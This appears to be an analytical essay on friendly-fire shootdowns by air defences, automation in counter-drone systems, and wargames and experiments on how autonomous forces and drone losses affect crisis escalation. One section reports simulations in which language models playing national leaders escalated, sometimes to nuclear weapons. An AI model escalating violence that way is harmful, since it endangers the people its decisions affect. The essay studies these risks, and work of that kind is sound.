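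| 06:54:05 | About 22 km, 12,370 feet, still climbing | The captain, told that the aircraft is diving and speeding up, turns the firing key. |
| 06:54:43 | 15 km, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits. |

The military code probably came from a different aircraft. The supervisor had pointed his IFF display at the airport when the airliner took off. The display did not follow a moving track automatically, and he left it pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds. Radio signals were carrying unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code. Aegis never attached that code to the airliner.

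Why anyone thought the aircraft was descending is harder to explain. The large screens couldn't show altitude in real time, so operators had to read the digits on a small display at their own console. Fogarty suggests that the petty officer may have misread the digits, or may have called out the range, which was falling, and listeners took it for the altitude. Some of the crew's later memories were also wrong. One operator remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the wreck passed through 33 seconds after the missile struck.

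Navy medical specialists whom Fogarty consulted called the underlying problem "scenario fulfillment". Once the crew expected an F-14 on an attack run, they unconsciously fitted new information to that story. The captain had also reorganised his watch for the Gulf. An officer beside him now handled the air picture, so the usual coordinator, who was inexperienced, worked mostly as a console operator. Nobody was well placed to check the reports. The officer beside the captain had the correct altitude on his console but didn't look at it. He later said he had seen no reason to doubt his colleagues.

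The 1988 shootdown was not a case of automation bias. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer. The software did not apply the first hostile label either. Its rule for doing so covered only tracks at very high altitude flying at 1,150 knots or more, and the airliner was flying at about 380.

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a dive may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it changed the captain's decision, because the captain would have had to treat as a threat any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and didn't answer. If Crowe was right, a better display might not have saved the airliner, because the captain was waiting for proof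 that it was harmless and its pilots, who weren't listening to the warning channels, couldn't provide any.

The frigate USS *Sides*, about 33 km away, was tracking the same aircraft. The frigate's captain judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and partly because he did not consider the F-14 very effective against ships. Some of his crew identified it as a commercial flight. *Sides* was not in a gun battle, which probably made the aircraft easier to assess.

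The crew had seven minutes and five seconds between first detecting the airliner and deciding to fire. The captain knew of a possible threat for about three minutes and forty seconds of that time, but spent most of it dealing with the boats and the jammed gun. Crist estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003

Patriot is a ground-based missile system with a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked on it in the late 1970s, describes it in a 2017 paper for the Washington think tank CNAS as one of the first American tactical weapons with what people now call lethal autonomy.

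The Patriot system's task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The software misclassified one friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and another as a ballistic missile. The batteries fired at both, killing the two crew of a British Tornado and the pilot of a US Navy jet. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

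The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, still considered Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused any damage. On the aircraft losses, the board often lacked the data to establish exact causes, but it identified three weaknesses:

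- **Identification.** The military IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.
- **Isolation.** Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft did not share a common picture of the sky, and a battery "can be very much alone".
- **Automation.** The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

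These weaknesses were more dangerous because there were far more friendly flights than Iraqi missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every Iraqi missile engaged. With some 60 batteries operating, the board estimated that there could have been millions of observations of friendly aircraft. If there were two million, even software that made a fatal misclassification only once in a million observations would have produced two engagements of friendly aircraft, alongside nine of Iraqi missiles. Friendly aircraft would then account for 18 per cent of engagements, the same share that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives for Patriot in the war.

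A person who knew how few missiles Iraq was firing might have doubted that a lone object in a sky full of friendly jets was a missile, but the operators were badly prepared to make that judgment. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had for twelve years trained the officers in charge of engagements mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, so their skill at keeping track of aircraft had atrophied. The Tornado's transponder also failed to identify it as friendly.

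It still made some sense to use an automatic mode. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) put the flight time of one Iraqi missile type at three to four minutes. They also compare the possible deaths from each kind of error, which were thousands if a crew let a chemical or nuclear warhead through and fewer than ten if it shot down a friendly aircraft. A crew that believes those numbers will accept quite a few false alarms to avoid missing such a warhead.

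The board recommended more operator control, but accepted that heavy missile attacks would need the automatic procedure. It also expected crews in future wars to face missiles and aircraft at the same time. In that case, neither operator control nor the automatic procedure is right for every track, and the crew needs a way to tell which tracks to examine more closely.

### How long is there to decide?

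A rough calculation shows when a crew can afford that closer look. Suppose a defence detects a target at distance $D$ and must hit it by distance $d$. The target flies straight in at speed $v$ and the interceptor flies out at speed $u$. The time left for people and software is

$$t = \frac{D-d}{v} - \frac{d}{u}.$$

If a defender detects a target 25 km away and must hit it no closer than 5 km, a drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 400 seconds to cover the 20 km in between, while a cruise missile flying at 240 metres per second takes about 83. The defender must launch early enough for its interceptor to reach the target by the 5 km point. A fast interceptor missile averaging 800 metres per second needs only about 6 seconds to fly that distance. A cheap interceptor drone flying at 60 metres per second needs about 83, which leaves more than five minutes before launch against the attacking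 drone and no time against the cruise missile.

A single slow drone therefore leaves defenders time to call a neighbouring unit, check flight plans, send up a jet or ask a superior. Terrain can remove much of that time. If hills hide the drone until it is 10 km away, defenders have only 100 seconds, and the interceptor's flight takes up part of that.

Large numbers of drones also leave less time for each decision. If forty arrive together, one operator has about 10 seconds for each, even if the interceptors take no time to arrive. If a cruise missile comes with them, an operator working at that pace will have looked at eight of the forty-one tracks by the time the missile reaches the 5 km line. Software could pick out the missile immediately by its speed, which is a good reason to let software sort the tracks. But a friendly jet returning to base is also much faster than the drones, so the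 same sorting would put it at the top of the list.

Most of the pressure to automate therefore comes from large and mixed attacks, and very little from a lone drone over a border in peacetime. Time alone isn't enough for a careful decision, though. The *Vincennes* crew had seven minutes, slightly more than the 400 seconds in the example, but the gun battle took up most of the captain's share of that time. A government that wants careful decisions about stray drones needs someone on duty who has nothing more urgent to do.

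### Shooting down friends during drone attacks

On 2 March 2026, soon after the war between the United States and Iran began in February, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E jets during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. The first official statement blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a missile battery, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the episode who suspected a Kuwaiti fighter. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays a report that a single jet fired three missiles while several Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before.

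New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* connects the losses to the 2003 Patriot errors, but the connection is weak if a fighter pilot fired the missiles. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots normally query the other aircraft's transponder and, if there is no friendly answer, go and look at it. Fear of drones may have contributed more to this incident than automation did.

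On 4 December 2026 an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, after Iranian drones and missiles had threatened ships and US forces there. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. The investigation was still under way two days later, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026).

A December 2024 case is the best documented of the recent ones because the US Navy has published its findings. On 22 December the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18 jets returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea, and hit one. Both crew members ejected safely. The carrier's group had just shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two one-way attack drones fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, and had reports of more drones in the air, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18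 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

*Gettysburg* was an Aegis cruiser of the same class as *Vincennes*. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) describes how the jets appeared on its screens as "unknown" and the crew took them for cruise missiles. The Navy later spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, so the equipment was part of the problem. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators also found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team couldn't help him regain it. The Navy's summary, which SeaWaves reprints, adds that the ship had trained too little with the rest of the group and that nobody on board challenged the mistake forcefully enough.

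On *Vincennes* too, one officer spoke up, to no effect. But in the official inquiries, Fogarty thought the captain of *Vincennes* had acted prudently on what his crew told him, whereas the *Gettysburg* investigators called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted by Task & Purpose.

### How automated are counter-drone defences now?

Much of the technology for automatic firing is old. In 1988, *Vincennes* had two close-in guns of a type that can automatically find, track and shoot an incoming missile. One was in automatic mode, but the crew had set a "hold fire" that stopped it from shooting.

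Current counter-drone systems typically combine radar, cameras and radio receivers, and software detects and tracks targets and often makes a first classification. Many systems wait for a person to approve each shot, but close-in guns can fire without approval once a crew switches them to automatic. Automatic jamming is easier to justify than automatic missile fire because jamming the wrong aircraft usually does less harm than hitting it.

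Armed forces rarely publish which mode a battery was in at a given time, so outsiders usually learn it only from an inquiry, if there is one. The captain of the *Gettysburg* decided to fire, and in Kuwait a pilot probably did. These cases are evidence about how tired or frightened people act in a crowded sky, so we can't use them to estimate how often an automatic mode would have made the same mistake.

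### Why none of these errors led to war

In most of these cases, air defences shot down aircraft from their own side. Britain was not going to go to war with the United States over the loss of a Tornado. After the Kuwaiti shootdown, US Central Command announced the loss and thanked Kuwait's forces for their efforts in the same statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). These incidents are good evidence that crews misclassify aircraft under pressure, but almost no evidence of how an adversary would respond.

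Friendly fire could still escalate a conflict if the victim's government blamed the enemy. That might have happened when the F-16 came down close to Iranian forces in December 2026, but Iranian officials said early on that another American aircraft had hit it, and the Americans confirmed this two days after the crash.

Flight 655 is the better test of whether a mistaken shootdown escalates a crisis, because the United States killed 290 people on an adversary's airliner. The two governments could also have disputed the law, with each claiming self-defence. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because its boats had started the fight, while Fogarty's team found that *Vincennes* had entered Iranian territorial waters during it. The first American account made things worse. Crowe had said that the aircraft was diving, was flying faster than 500 miles per hour and was outside its air corridor. The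 Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares this account with the inquiry's findings, and all three claims were wrong. The Pentagon published the correction more than six weeks after the shootdown.

Iran did not go to war over the shootdown, most likely because it was in no condition to. It was losing ground to Iraq after almost eight years of fighting, and it accepted a ceasefire later that July. It had also fought the US Navy in April, and several of its ships were sunk or severely damaged. The United States eventually paid the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability, according to The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents.

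Iran's leaders also had days to choose their response, and they had no automated force ready to answer the missiles within seconds. A stronger state, or one that had automated its first response, might have reacted differently. The closest recent parallel is the crash of an Azerbaijani airliner in December 2024, which killed 38 people. In October 2025, Vladimir Putin acknowledged that Russian missiles fired during a Ukrainian drone attack had exploded near the plane. Relations between Russia and Azerbaijan suffered badly for months, but Azerbaijan, which is far weaker than Russia, did not respond with force.

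## A RAND wargame in which autonomous systems escalated a crisis

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) in which both sides of an invented crisis had automated forces ready to fire back. In the mistaken shootdowns of 1988, 2003 and later years, the other side had no such forces. The researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed can make a crisis escalate at machine speed, as Wong put it in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020).

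### How the game went

The game took place in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it. All of them had AI and autonomous systems, and the players could choose how much autonomy to allow. Junichi Fukuda recounted the moves in a December 2020 article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a private foundation in Tokyo:

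1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", China's central AI system for supporting decisions. This had little effect, because the carrier wasn't modern enough to depend on Laoshi.
2. The United States and Japan held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China just watched.
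3. China's AI directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans couldn't see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
4. China moved to unrestricted submarine operations and used AI and ship-based drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. It sank a Japanese cargo ship that had no crew.
5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies decided that this was unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard. These were the first deaths.
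6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets near the Senkakus, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range and China declared victory. The American side said that it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

Before the wargame, Wong's team speculated that robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. That was true for a while, but Wong recalls that it was "a different game" once people had died.

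RAND found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The turning point seems to be the fifth move, an example of inadvertent escalation in the strict sense. China may have seen attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft as low-risk because they killed nobody, but the allies considered them serious enough to justify sinking a submarine.

It's harder to see what speed contributed. A blockade is slow, and in Fukuda's account people decided to sink the submarine. He puts more weight on two other causes: nobody could tell what the AI-directed moves meant, and attacking a machine felt low-stakes. Wong's summary is that "the machines escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage", which covers strange as well as fast behaviour.

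### Autonomy as a signal

The players used autonomy settings to show resolve. Setting a ship's defences to fully autonomous is a way to warn opponents to keep away, because nobody aboard will hesitate. Schelling described the general tactic of making a threat believable by giving up the freedom to back down. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experimental work in which automated nuclear threats may have been more credible because they reduced human control.

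A rival can't tell from outside whether a ship's defences are autonomous or under its captain's control, though, and an announcement that they are autonomous might be a bluff. China's lack of reaction in the second move could mean that the signal deterred it, that it didn't believe the signal, or that it never planned to attack the exercise. If the threat is real, it also applies to a drone that strays too close by accident.

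RAND also found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. Several players in UNIDIR's 2018 exercise similarly thought that a government shows more commitment by sending people. But in RAND's game, allies did not necessarily see replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment. These findings are compatible if allies care mainly about whether the forces can fight, while an enemy also considers how the sender would react to losing them.

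RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. This is plausible because such signals are often subtle and depend on context. A fleet that turns away may be backing down or moving to a better firing position, and a person might guess which from a speech given the night before. But in the game, people had trouble reading a machine, and there is no clear case of a machine missing an offer to de-escalate, so the claim about de-escalation is more of a forecast than an observation.

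Wong and colleagues conclude more generally that escalation is least likely if people make the decisions and the forces at risk are mostly machines, because people can choose to stop and losing machines matters less than losing crews. It is most likely if machines decide and the forces at risk have crews. In the game, the allies were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. But the safer arrangement also left the allies reacting to China's moves, so a military that wants to win has a reason to avoid it.

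RAND calls the work exploratory, and one game can't support much stronger claims. RAND ran no comparison game with ordinary crewed forces, so the same players might have fired missiles at each other even without autonomous systems. The designers also had to guess how future machines would behave. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) points out that wargames in general push players to act when real governments often wouldn't. The game is good evidence that such a sequence can make sense to its players, but it doesn't show how likely the sequence is.

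### Two patrols that shoot back

A smaller example isolates the effect of speed. Suppose two invented neighbours, Arva and Belmar, each patrol their side of a disputed strait with ten drones and an uncrewed boat carrying eight missiles. Both boats follow the same rule: if the other patrol shoots down one of our drones, shoot down one of theirs. On its own, the rule looks moderate, because it stops an opponent from shooting down drones without losing any, and it never destroys two drones in response to the loss of one.

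One morning Arva's boat mistakes a turning Belmari drone for an attacker and fires. The missile takes 10 seconds to arrive. Belmar's boat takes 5 seconds to register the loss and fire back, Arva's boat then does the same, and a missile leaves every 15 seconds. If every missile hits, the sixteenth and last leaves 225 seconds after the first. Each side loses eight drones in just under four minutes, and neither government hears about it until ten minutes have passed.

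Each government then receives a true report that the other side has shot down eight of its drones. Arva's report adds that a Belmari drone was attacking, because the software recorded it that way. Both governments could therefore sincerely claim self-defence.

The exchange continued because each boat treated the reply to its last shot as a new attack, and neither boat's rules limited the number of replies. With five minutes between launches, both boats would still fire all their missiles under the same rules, but this would take 75 minutes. Only the third missile would be leaving when the capitals heard about the exchange, so people would have a chance to interrupt it.

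A delay therefore helps only if somebody uses it. If both boats wait a minute after each loss and then fire anyway, nine missiles still leave before the capitals hear. A human veto can do more, but its value depends on how often people use it. Suppose an officer must approve every reply and does so with probability $p$ each time. The expected number of missiles, including the first, is

$$1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{15} = \frac{1-p^{16}}{1-p}.$$

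The average is about two missiles if officers approve half of the replies and about eight if they approve nine in ten. Automation bias raises $p$, as does having only five seconds to intervene, and distance may too. In 2024, Breaking Defense reported on another wargame, set in the South China Sea, with large uncrewed forces on both sides. It noted that remote control sharply limits what an operator can perceive, even when the link works.

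Either side can stop the exchange by holding its fire. If Belmar's officer refuses to fire after the first loss, Arva's boat has no shot to respond to, and the crisis starts with one lost drone instead of sixteen. Waiting is risky if the attack is real, because Arva could use the time to destroy the rest of the patrol. But the patrol is uncrewed, so the officer is risking money rather than lives. A captain with sailors aboard would find it much harder to wait, which is a point in favour of uncrewed patrols, provided that the rules require waiting.

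### Flash wars and the fear of losing quickly

The idea of a flash war extends this kind of exchange to whole armed forces. Paul Scharre, who prepared UNIDIR's exercise, popularised a comparison with the "flash crash" in American stock markets on 6 May 2010. An automated program sold a very large number of futures contracts into an already unsettled market, and other programs reacted to the falling price and to each other. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Nobody intended this to happen, and each program was following a rule that made sense for its owner.

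The crash stopped after an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the stock exchanges later cancelled many of the worst trades. A flash war would be worse in these respects, because no authority can pause both hostile states and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards. But trading programs operate in a single market and react in thousandths of a second, whereas missiles take time to reach their targets and eventually run out. Most weapons also never come within range of each other in peacetime. A local clash like the one in the strait seems much more plausible than a whole war fought this way.

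Speed might also make a crisis more dangerous before anybody fires. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that as AI speeds up conventional war between nuclear powers, a government may fear losing before its leaders can make a reasoned decision. It may then prepare to launch its nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or authorize commanders in advance to launch them. Horowitz adds that time pressure makes people rely on intuition instead of deliberate thought.

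Surveillance could add to the pressure. If drones and software could continuously track a country's mobile missile launchers, that country might doubt it could still retaliate after an attack and feel pressure to use its missiles first. An air force without nuclear weapons would face the same pressure if it expected to lose its runways in the first hour. This danger differs from the exchange in the strait because a person decides to strike first, out of fear of the other side's speed.

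Horowitz doubts that much of this tracking would work in practice. Knowing where a launcher is at one moment isn't enough, because it will have moved by the time a weapon arrives. An attacker would have to track and hit all the launchers at once while the defender tried to hide them.

### Reasons to expect restraint

Many frightening scenarios require governments to act against their own interests. Horowitz argues that leaders generally want to avoid limiting their own choices, and that militaries want weapons that work, which rules out weapons they can't control. The United States, Britain, France and China have said that they will keep AI out of the key decisions on nuclear use. By most accounts, even the Soviet Perimeter system, probably the best-known attempt at automated retaliation, left the last step to people. If it detected a nuclear attack and the general staff didn't respond, it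 would pass launch authority to local commanders.

Analysts of a US–China conflict expect similar caution with conventional weapons. Harvard's Belfer Center thinks American policymakers would probably limit autonomous weapons in a Chinese blockade of Taiwan because of the risk of escalation. On the Chinese side, the maritime analyst Hu writes in *AI and the future of sea power* that, for the same reason, operators cannot give autonomous platforms full freedom on confrontational missions. These are predictions by outsiders, but it is reassuring that people on both sides see the problem.

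This argument is strongest for nuclear weapons and weaker for decisions made at lower levels. No president wants software to start a nuclear war, but a president may never hear about the rule an uncrewed boat follows when it loses a drone. Different offices could each make small, reasonable decisions to automate that together produce a result no leader would have approved.

A compromise is to automate defence but not retaliation. Fukuda considers air defences less of an escalation risk than offensive systems, apart from the danger of hitting the wrong aircraft. In the strait, a boat could then fire automatically at an incoming missile but would need a person's approval to fire at the other side's drones. Belmar's boat would have tried to intercept the first missile, and whether or not it succeeded, Arva's boat would have had no loss to respond to.

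The compromise works well against missiles, because a state that fires a missile doesn't expect to get it back. It works less well against drones, because the two states may disagree about whether shooting one down was defence. If the drone's owner has automated its response to such losses, an act the other state considers defensive still starts the exchange. To avoid this, both states would have to agree on what counts as defence, and neither can see the other's rules.

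The best-controlled experiment on these questions found that AI had no significant effect on how people handled the opening of a crisis. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes games from 2023 with 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security. CSIS randomly divided them into two groups facing the same nuclear rival, and only one group knew the extent of the rival's AI capabilities. Each player chose three of 24 possible responses, and the two groups' choices did not differ significantly. Most players combined diplomacy or other pressure with military measures, and nobody relied on a single kind of response. The group that didn't know the rival's capabilities sought more diplomatic contact, apparently to reduce its uncertainty.

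CSIS concludes that AI isn't inherently escalatory and complains that others have asserted the danger of flash wars without testing it. The complaint is fair, but CSIS's experiment didn't test that danger either, because people made every decision, the rival followed a script, and no automated weapon could fire at another. With 29 players, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. The result suggests that experienced officials stay calm when they hear that a rival uses AI, but it doesn't show what happens if two automated systems encounter each other before those officials know about it.

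CSIS also argues that wars are rare, so an algorithm trained on past data would usually predict that a suspicious move isn't the start of one. That might be true of a system that estimates an enemy's intentions. An air-defence system has a narrower task, and in 2003 Patriot batteries misidentified friendly aircraft without making any prediction about war.

Horowitz reconciles the two sides by comparing how much people trust a technology with how well it works. When it is new, they may trust it too much and stop checking it. After some accidents, they may trust it too little, even though it has improved. With experience, their trust matches its performance more closely. The first period is the most dangerous, especially if people are so enthusiastic that they put a system into service before it is reliable.

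This seems sensible, but it assumes that armed forces have time to learn. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected machines to need about 45 years to do mathematical research, but AI systems were proving famous conjectures by 2026. Operators may learn the weaknesses of one version of a system and soon be working with another. Horowitz says there isn't yet enough evidence to settle whether AI makes nuclear crises more or less stable. There is more evidence on conventional weapons but, as the air-defence cases show, it includes many mistaken shots and hardly any automated replies.

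### Language models as leaders

Since 2024, researchers have also had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders in simulated crises. In the first widely cited study, Rivera and colleagues had five models each play eight invented countries over 14 simulated days, running each simulation ten times. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and even to nuclear weapons, according to Elbaum and Panter's summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025).

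Elbaum and Panter then repeated the simulation that began without a conflict, using a small model, Mistral-7B, and ten runs for each setting. Making the model's output less random lowered its average escalation score by 48 per cent. Adding fewer than fifty words that told it to think about de-escalation before acting lowered the score by 57 per cent, which suggests that the original result depended partly on how the researchers had worded the instructions.

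Payne ran the largest recent set of simulated nuclear crises, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. No model ever gave in or withdrew, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. League and Dawson cite a 95 per cent rate of tactical nuclear use in these simulations. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won three-quarters of those with one, partly because it became willing to use nuclear weapons when time was about to run out. But six months earlier, in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), Payne had found that models facing diplomatic and border disputes chose to escalate in only one of more than 700 decisions.

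League and Dawson's own simulation offers a possible explanation. Their AI players, leading two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear war broke out only when League and Dawson instructed that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell whether the objective or some other feature of the game made the difference. Most of the models in these studies are well behind the best ones available at the end of 2026. Across these studies, behaviour depends heavily on the set-up, so it would be a mistake to quote any one escalation rate as a property of AI.

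None of these experiments tells us much about automated fire. When a language model advises a president, somebody reads the advice, and the president has at least minutes to reject it. The main risk is that tired officials accept bad advice. Air-defence software has a much narrower task, such as classifying an object as a missile or not, and in automatic mode that classification fires the weapon. The software can't favour escalation or restraint in a border dispute, because the dispute isn't one of its inputs. An AI adviser could still add to the danger of automated fire by recommending that the air defences be switched to automatic as a show of resolve, as the human players did in RAND's game.

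## Experiments on how officials respond when a drone is shot down

RAND ran no comparison game, so nobody can tell whether its players would have acted differently if the aircraft they lost had carried pilots. Lin-Greenberg, an MIT political scientist who once served in the US Air Force, made that comparison in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) by giving teams of military professionals the same crisis and changing only whether the aircraft they lost had a crew. The results are probably the best evidence that drones make crises easier to contain.

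### Seven teams and one lost aircraft

The 28 players all had military experience, and half had worked in air defence or with drones. Their ranks ranged from enlisted soldier to colonel. Lin-Greenberg divided them at random into seven teams. Each team played an American planning staff and had thirty minutes to advise a senior commander on how to respond.

In the scenario, the invented country of Katunia has a territorial dispute with Dakastan, an invented American ally, and fires a missile at an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace. The wreckage lands in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12, a crewed aircraft that does similar work, and that its crew of four was dead.

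The teams wrote their own plans instead of choosing from a list. Lin-Greenberg then ranked the plans by intensity, placing military strikes above a show of force and a show of force above a diplomatic protest. None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended strikes. They proposed protests, a threat of sanctions, a higher state of alert, a show of force, or moving later flights away from the border. All three teams that lost a crew included strikes, and two also sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

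Seven teams is a small sample, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If three of the seven teams would have struck whatever the type of aircraft, the chance that all three would be in the crewed group is 1 in 35.

The discussions were less clear-cut than the totals. One of the drone teams first agreed to destroy the missile site, then backed down for fear of escalation. One of the three crewed teams planned to attack only forces that interfered with recovering the bodies, which isn't really retaliation for the shootdown. If we count only the two teams that planned to hit Katunian military sites regardless, the probability of such a split arising by chance rises to 1 in 7. The difference is still in the same direction, but it needs support from larger samples.

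### Does it matter whether the pilot survives?

Unlike the wargame, surveys can separate the effect of having a crew on board from the effect of four deaths. For *Remote Controlled Restraint*, the dissertation behind the article, Lin-Greenberg (2019) asked 78 American officers and 1,609 members of the American public about a rival shooting down a reconnaissance aircraft in international airspace. Some read about a Global Hawk drone, and others about a crewed U-2 whose pilot had been rescued, captured or killed. They chose one of five responses: nothing, a diplomatic protest, sanctions, a show of force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site.

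| What the rival shot down | Officers choosing an airstrike | Officers choosing a strike or show of force | Public choosing an airstrike | Public choosing a strike or show of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 21% | 37% | 8% | 20% |
| U-2, pilot rescued | 32% | 53% | 16% | 36% |
| U-2, pilot captured | 26% | 68% | 21% | 50% |
| U-2, pilot killed | 57% | 81% | 27% | 47% |

Among the officers, the pilot's death made the largest difference to support for an airstrike, but each group had only about twenty officers, so one different answer would move a figure by about five percentage points. The public sample gives firmer evidence that a crew matters even when nobody dies. Support for a military response was 20 per cent after the loss of a drone and 36 per cent after the loss of a crewed aircraft whose pilot was rescued. A later survey of 158 officers, which Lin-Greenberg used to check the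 wargame, also found milder responses to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

Restraint was far from universal, though. Roughly one officer in five still wanted to bomb the missile site over a drone.

### Why the teams held back

Lin-Greenberg calls the effect "remote-controlled restraint" and gives two reasons for it. First, a government that has lost only a machine has less need to disable the rival's air defences to protect its people. Second, its officials feel less anger, which tends to make people want revenge and accept more risk to get it. Losing a drone is also easier to ignore or deny, because the rival has no prisoner to show on television.

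The players' remarks fit this account. An Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Players who had lost a drone asked where to bury the survivors and joked that Katunia was helping the Air Force to retire old equipment.

The evidence that calculation drove the responses is stronger than the evidence that revenge did. Most of the arguments in both groups were about preventing the next attack. Nobody used words like "vengeance", though this may reflect the players' training in the law of armed conflict. Few officers mentioned emotions when they explained their survey answers. The bodies mattered for a more practical reason, since recovering them was grounds for entering Katunia. Only one of the drone teams would have sent anyone to recover the wreckage, and only if it was easy.

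The drone teams were also more worried about looking weak than Lin-Greenberg had expected. One team planned to have fighter jets escort future drone flights and threatened to use force if Katunia fired again. That response is mild in the short term, but it puts pilots back within range of the missiles and commits the United States to a larger response next time.

### More flights and more shooting

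Governments lose little when a drone is shot down, which also affects their decisions to use one. Lin-Greenberg asked the 78 officers whether they would recommend an attack on a rival's chemical weapons plant. All were told that the enemy had a 50 per cent chance of attacking the force and that the mission had a moderate chance of success. With drones, 63 per cent would have recommended the attack, compared with 31 per cent with crewed bombers and 8 per cent with special forces on the ground.

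The public cared less about this. In one survey of 303 people, the type of force made no significant difference. In the larger survey, 77 per cent approved of a drone attack that was likely to succeed, and 61 per cent approved of the same attack with crewed aircraft. But only 40 per cent approved of a drone attack that was likely to fail, so people don't support a mission just because nobody on their own side can die in it.

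CNAS's *Game of Drones* found the same willingness to take risks in an earlier game with live opponents. Over two days in October 2015, four teams representing major powers, a minor power and an armed group played 12 scenarios. State teams sent drones over rivals' territory when crewed aircraft might have been too risky, and used them to join conflicts that had little political support at home. Teams tended to choose crewed forces when they wanted to show resolve. The armed group fitted fake missiles to an unarmed drone, filmed it over an enemy base and published the video as a deterrent.

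The state teams in that exercise did not hesitate to shoot down drones they found over their territory. Trying to escort the drones out worked less well because nobody was sure how to contact the operator. CNAS concludes that drones let governments act with less risk of a strong response but create more opportunities for miscalculation. The exercise had no comparison group without drones, so it cannot show how much drones changed the outcome.

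Lin-Greenberg had the 78 officers read about an armed aircraft that was approaching a coalition base in the Middle East and not answering its radio. Fifty-one per cent would have shot it down if it was an Iranian-made Shahed 129 drone, compared with 10 per cent if it was a crewed Su-25 jet. This agrees with what American officials told CSIS about naval commanders.

The same seven wargame teams faced a similar intruder, and in their discussions they classified it differently depending on whether it had a crew. Teams facing a jet wondered whether the pilot was lost, defecting or flying with a broken radio. Teams facing a drone were quicker to assume an attack, although it flew the same course as the jet and had made the same low passes over military posts. They also tended to skip steps such as warning shots, so a drone that has strayed gets fewer chances to leave.

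### Do milder incidents outweigh more of them?

Lin-Greenberg expects drones to produce more military confrontations, each less likely to escalate. *The Remote Revolution* (Vercesi, 2026) describes a February 2026 talk in which he called the increase in confrontations a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when they don't bear all the consequences. Whether total risk rises or falls depends on which effect is larger, and the officers' answers allow a rough calculation.

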